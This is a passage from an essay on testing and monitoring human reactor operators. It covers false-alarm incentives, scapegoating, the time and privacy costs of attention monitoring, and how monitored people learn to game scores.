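An operator who expects punishment for a false alarm may wait too long to shut down a reactor, however well she understands the plant. Suppose a needless shutdown costs $100,000 and an accident costs $20 million. Even counting only money, she should shut down whenever the chance of an accident exceeds 0.5 percent. Near that threshold, 199 of every 200 shutdowns will turn out to be needless, although each was the right decision at the time.

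An employer should therefore judge a shutdown by what the operator could know when she ordered it, and guarantee that she will not lose pay or a promotion over an honest mistake. An examiner can check whether the guarantee works by asking what happened to the last few people who stopped the plant when nothing was wrong. If nobody has done so for years, the plant may be unusually reliable, or the operators may be afraid to act. Operators who shut down at every odd reading still need training.

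Blame can also fall unfairly on the operator. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can give overseers responsibility without the power to prevent harm, then make them scapegoats when something goes wrong. An employer could misuse a test record in the same way, by citing an operator's old pass to argue that an accident must have been her fault. The examiner should state on each result what it does and does not establish.

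### What testing costs the people tested

The simulator work takes about 44 hours per operator, or 220 hours a year in total, which is 2.5 percent of the time the control room is staffed. Someone else has to cover those hours. The random probes take less than a minute per shift for most operators, but the alarms can take longer. If each of the 14 false alarms from a single sensor interrupted an operator for a minute, they would distract her for 14 minutes per shift. An article in Reason, a magazine sceptical of regulation, reports a similar worry that the EU's distraction warnings for cars will themselves distract drivers.

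Privacy is harder to measure. The article also notes that cars may keep only the data their warning systems need to function, but that it is unclear how anyone will enforce this. However, a score is hard for an examiner to check without the raw data. One compromise is to keep the scores and a short recording around each alarm, delete the recordings after a fixed period, and let operators see everything held about them.

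Body signals can reveal more about an operator than whether she is paying attention. According to Langer and colleagues, the EU's AI Act prohibits systems that infer emotions in high-risk settings but allows systems that infer physical states such as fatigue. They note that fatigue can also be a symptom of depression, and ask whether detecting it would still be allowed in that case. An employer who only wants to know whether an operator is awake could accidentally learn about her health. That is a good reason to ask her a question about the plant instead of measuring body signals, when the question would work as well.

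Constant monitoring may also be stressful, particularly for an attentive operator who keeps getting warnings to pay attention. Keeping the frequent measures out of pay and promotion decisions would probably help. It would also make the measures more accurate, because people who depend on a score learn to raise it however they can. IIHS reported that Tesla drivers let fewer warnings escalate as the weeks passed, but paid less attention around each one. Employers can create the same problem elsewhere, for example by rewarding reviewers for accepting an AI system's output quickly.

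A programme with several layers of measurement can detect gaming, because when engagement really improves, the measures that are easy to game should improve together with the ones that are hard to game. If gaze scores rise from 80 to 95 percent over a year but operators catch no more planted faults than before, they have probably learned to raise their scores without paying more attention. The examiner should then stop relying on the gaze score until planted faults and drills show that it reflects engagement again.
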